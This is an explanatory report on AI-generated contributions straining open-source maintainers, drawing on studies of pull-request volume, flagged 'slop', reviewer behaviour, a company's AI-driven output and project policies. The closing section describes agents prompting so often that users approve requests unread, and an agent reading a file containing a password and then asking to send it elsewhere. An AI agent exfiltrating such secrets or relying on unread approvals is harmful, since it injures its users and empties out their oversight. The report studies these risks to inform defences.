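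Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but money alone can't explain it. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties through HackerOne, which hosted curl's programme, and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly. He doesn't know why curl fared worse.

According to Baltes and colleagues, Stenberg reported by October 2026 that invented vulnerabilities had largely disappeared. The end of the bounty may have driven away the worst senders, but AI models also improved in those months, and no comparison separates the two effects. Accurate AI-assisted reports still arrived in large numbers, and many ran to hundreds of repetitive lines. The team couldn't simply ignore a long report that was probably right, so it still had a great deal to read.

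### What changed in 294 projects in 2025

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the same pressure across 294 popular projects on GitHub, using 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025. They had no group of projects without AI for comparison, so they compared 2025 with a forecast:

1. For each week, they counted the pull requests and calculated the share that maintainers merged.
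2. A statistical model learned the usual level and weekly variation of each measure from 2023 and 2024.
3. The model projected those patterns into 2025.
4. The researchers treated the gap between the projection and the actual figures as the effect of the change.

The table shows the gaps for all contributors, recurring contributors, and one-time contributors, who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue (a bug report or request).

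| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week | Change in number | Change in merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.9% | −3.45% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.18% |

The last figure is a relative change. It corresponds to a fall of about nine percentage points, from roughly one half to two fifths.

One-time contributors sent only about 5% of the extra pull requests, or one more a week for every twelve projects, so the increase doesn't seem to have come mainly from strangers. The merge rate for one-time contributors could have fallen because their work got worse or because maintainers, tired of slop, became stricter with people they didn't know. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

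The merge rates are also hard to reconcile. If the rate fell by 3.45% for one group and 18.18% for the other, and the mix of the two hardly changed, the overall fall should lie between those figures, but the reported fall is 1.06%. The researchers fitted a separate model to each measure, and the projections may be inconsistent, so the exact sizes of the changes deserve little weight.

Comparing 2025 with the two years before it can show that the year was different, but not that AI caused the difference. Afroz and colleagues chose 2025 because complaints from developers converged then and AI tools had become routine. They did not observe who used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes that year, such as GitHub's growth, could have contributed. Some projects were also growing before 2025. Kibana, a data-visualisation program, went from 303 pull requests a week in 2023 to 364 in 2024 and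 545 in 2025. In a model that assumes the old level would have continued, some of that earlier growth would appear as an effect of 2025.

As a check, the researchers pretended the change had happened in January 2024. The analysis then showed no false effect on pull requests but did show one on issues, which suggests that issues were changing before 2025. The researchers report this check only for all contributors together, not for the 18.18% figure.

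The study also can't distinguish people from autonomous agents. The researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, but an agent using its user's account looks like a person in the data.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) relied on the maintainers' own judgement of what counted as slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

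The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed near that level, at 327 in June and 335 in July. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python tool Click, accounted for 42% of the total, while the typical affected project had four or five.

These counts depend on how projects label slop as well as on how much they receive. If a project receives 40 poor pull requests every month and starts labelling them in May, its count jumps from zero to 40. Fourteen projects had their first flagged pull request in May, more than in any other month, and some of them may have already had the problem and only then started labelling it. A project that closes slop without using any of the search terms is counted as having none. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their total as a lower bound and warn that the rise may partly reflect the spread of the word "slop".

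Labelling also affects the outcomes. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests, but they mostly apply the label to work they have decided to reject, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI-written contributions in general succeed.

Maintainers usually dealt with these pull requests quickly. They closed half of the ones they rejected within about six and a half hours, and the typical one drew a single comment. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, although 339 of these were in the two largest projects. Fast closure limits the attention each pull request takes, but a contributor who made an honest mistake learns nothing from it.

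The study identifies accounts but not who operated them. Most of the 1,074 accounts had only one flagged pull request, while one had 52. Any of these accounts could have been run by a person who pasted in generated code or by an agent that chose the task and submitted the work itself.

### Polite reviewers

Reviewers seem to resent AI-written code less than the complaints suggest. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on coding agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's pull requests.

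The complaints come from a selective sample. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), the earlier study behind Baltes and colleagues' argument, analysed 1,154 posts in discussions where developers used the phrase "AI slop". People who had no trouble with AI contributions were unlikely to appear in those discussions.

But the study of tone has the opposite gap, because it can't include a maintainer who closes a pull request in silence, as many did in Raskin and colleagues' sample. Its classifier was trained on ordinary English and may misread technical discussion. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that many pull requests by agents come from the account of a developer who often works on the project, so a reviewer may be polite because the sender is a colleague.

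Reviewers can also be polite about contributions they distrust. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If reviewers do require more evidence, each AI-written pull request takes more of their attention, whatever tone they use.

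Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers are missing faults. In one project, agents' code duplicated existing functions considerably more often than people's code did, yet reviewers' comments across all the projects were no harsher on agents' code. A duplicated function does no harm until someone fixes a bug in one copy and overlooks the other.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a general collapse, from a software firm whose staff submitted the work. In June 2025, the firm set out to double its output of pull requests with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of them, mostly through coding tools that employees directed. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that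 undid earlier changes did not rise.

The company coped partly by reviewing less. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterward, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The next table multiplies those totals by the shares that He and colleagues report.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a review by a person | 89 | 211 |
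| With a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no review by a person | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have each given about as much careful attention as before, and most of the extra pull requests got a quick approval, an automated review or both. AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

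The stable share of reversals is reassuring but doesn't settle whether this was safe. A company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people who look less closely may notice fewer faults. Some faults also take longer to appear than the study lasted. He and colleagues say their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a slow one.

Volunteer projects would find it hard to copy the company. Its managers knew every contributor, paid the reviewers and gave developers AI tools without a spending limit. They could also decide that a change needed no human review, which is a much larger risk for a maintainer who doesn't know the contributor.

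### Bans, disclosure and limits

In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected the rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and communities. Some reject AI-written work altogether. Others allow it if the contributor discloses it and takes responsibility, and a third group applies the same quality rules to everyone.

A ban is hard to enforce. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 13.9% of the pull requests disclosed the use of AI at the start, and another 1.6% disclosed it only after a maintainer asked. A ban that relied on disclosure would have missed the other 84.5%. It would mostly keep out honest people, the same problem Hardin saw in relying on conscience. Maintainers can judge by appearance instead, and in 117 cases they gave "looks AI" as a reason, but they may then reject a newcomer who wrote every line without AI.

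Disclosing AI use doesn't by itself save a reviewer any time. Baltes and colleagues argue that every contribution should come with evidence that it works, whether a person or an AI wrote it. For a bug fix, software can run the contributor's new test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass. This moves some of the work from the reviewer to the contributor. Stenberg credits this kind of automation for curl's lack of trouble with pull requests, since nobody there needs to look at one until it has passed about 200 checks. Software can't check a security report this way unless the sender includes a program that demonstrates the fault.

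In June 2026, GitHub let projects limit how many open pull requests a person without write access may have. This hardly restricts newcomers, because a first contribution needs only one, but it may not achieve much. Based on the averages that Raskin and colleagues report, the 1,786 flagged pull requests came from about 1,207 combinations of sender and project. Even a rule that each sender could only ever open one pull request per project would have stopped only 579 of them, or 32%. GitHub's limit is weaker because a sender can open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes the first. It works best against an agent that submits dozens at once from one account.

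Graduated sanctions have the same weakness. Baltes and colleagues recommend returning an incomplete contribution the first time and restricting the sender after repeated violations, but the restriction doesn't affect a sender who never comes back.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners which responses their projects were likely to adopt. The table lists eight of the eleven responses and what a genuine newcomer would have to do under each.

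| Response | Likely to adopt | What a newcomer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% | Must fix failures before a person looks |
| Immediate closure for warning signs, such as a huge rewrite | 71% | May lose a clumsy first attempt |
| Proof that the contributor understands the change | 67% | Must explain the work |
| Disclosure of AI use | 63% | Must fill in a form, and may meet prejudice |
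| Approval of the plan before submission | 62% | Must wait before starting |
| AI tool as first reviewer | 48% | May get wrong or confusing comments |
| Verified identity or a recommendation from a member | 39% | Must reveal personal details or know somebody |
| More people to sort submissions, in rotation | 34% | Nothing extra |

The only response that adds human reviewing time is the least popular, because someone has to supply that time. Respondents reported what they intended to do, and the survey didn't test whether any response works. Contributors can also ask a chatbot to write the explanation meant to prove that they understand their contribution, though a live conversation would be harder to fake.

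Projects can also switch off pull requests from outsiders. This ends the queue at once but can leave the project short of maintainers later. Suppose ten maintainers review two submissions each a week, two leave every year, and two newcomers normally replace them. If the project shuts out outside pull requests and no newcomers join, four maintainers remain after three years, and capacity falls from 20 submissions a week to eight. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap". Their data end in 2025, too early to show whether projects that closed are losing maintainers this way.

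Rules that apply only to outsiders also don't prevent overuse by insiders. Yang and colleagues describe a member of the technical committee of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, who submitted 19,000 lines of code he had generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. A limit on the size of each pull request would have addressed the reviewers' problem more directly than a ban.

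### One person, several agents

Autonomous agents also draw on the attention of the people who run them. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If a user runs six agents and each asks every five minutes, the user gets 72 requests an hour. At a minute each, reading them properly would take 72 minutes. Either the agents wait or the user starts approving requests unread. A user who reads one request in three will miss about two-thirds of the dangerous ones.

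The user chose to run six agents and can stop any of them, so this is a commons only in the wider sense. But each agent's developer decides how often it prompts the user, without knowing how many other agents do the same. A cautious developer may add another prompt because answering it seems to take only a minute.

People who run many agents seem to have less of their code reviewed by others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how often somebody other than the author reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed near 80% for work without signs of AI but fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many coding agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were common, so their working habits explain part of the gap.

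*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar habit in open-source projects. Of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Newcomers who use AI tools can therefore sometimes get code merged that nobody else has checked.

Both studies measure whether a second person reviewed the agent's work, but not whether the developer who submitted it had read it. The developer may have checked every line before submitting. But if the developer approved the agent's steps out of habit and no one else reviewed the result, nobody has examined the work.

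Users could review each request more carefully if they received fewer prompts. If 60 of the 72 requests are only to read a file, the software can allow those automatically, and the user can read the other 12 in 12 minutes. But the software then has to sort the requests correctly. Reading a file is usually harmless, but if the file contains a password, the agent may next request to send that password somewhere.
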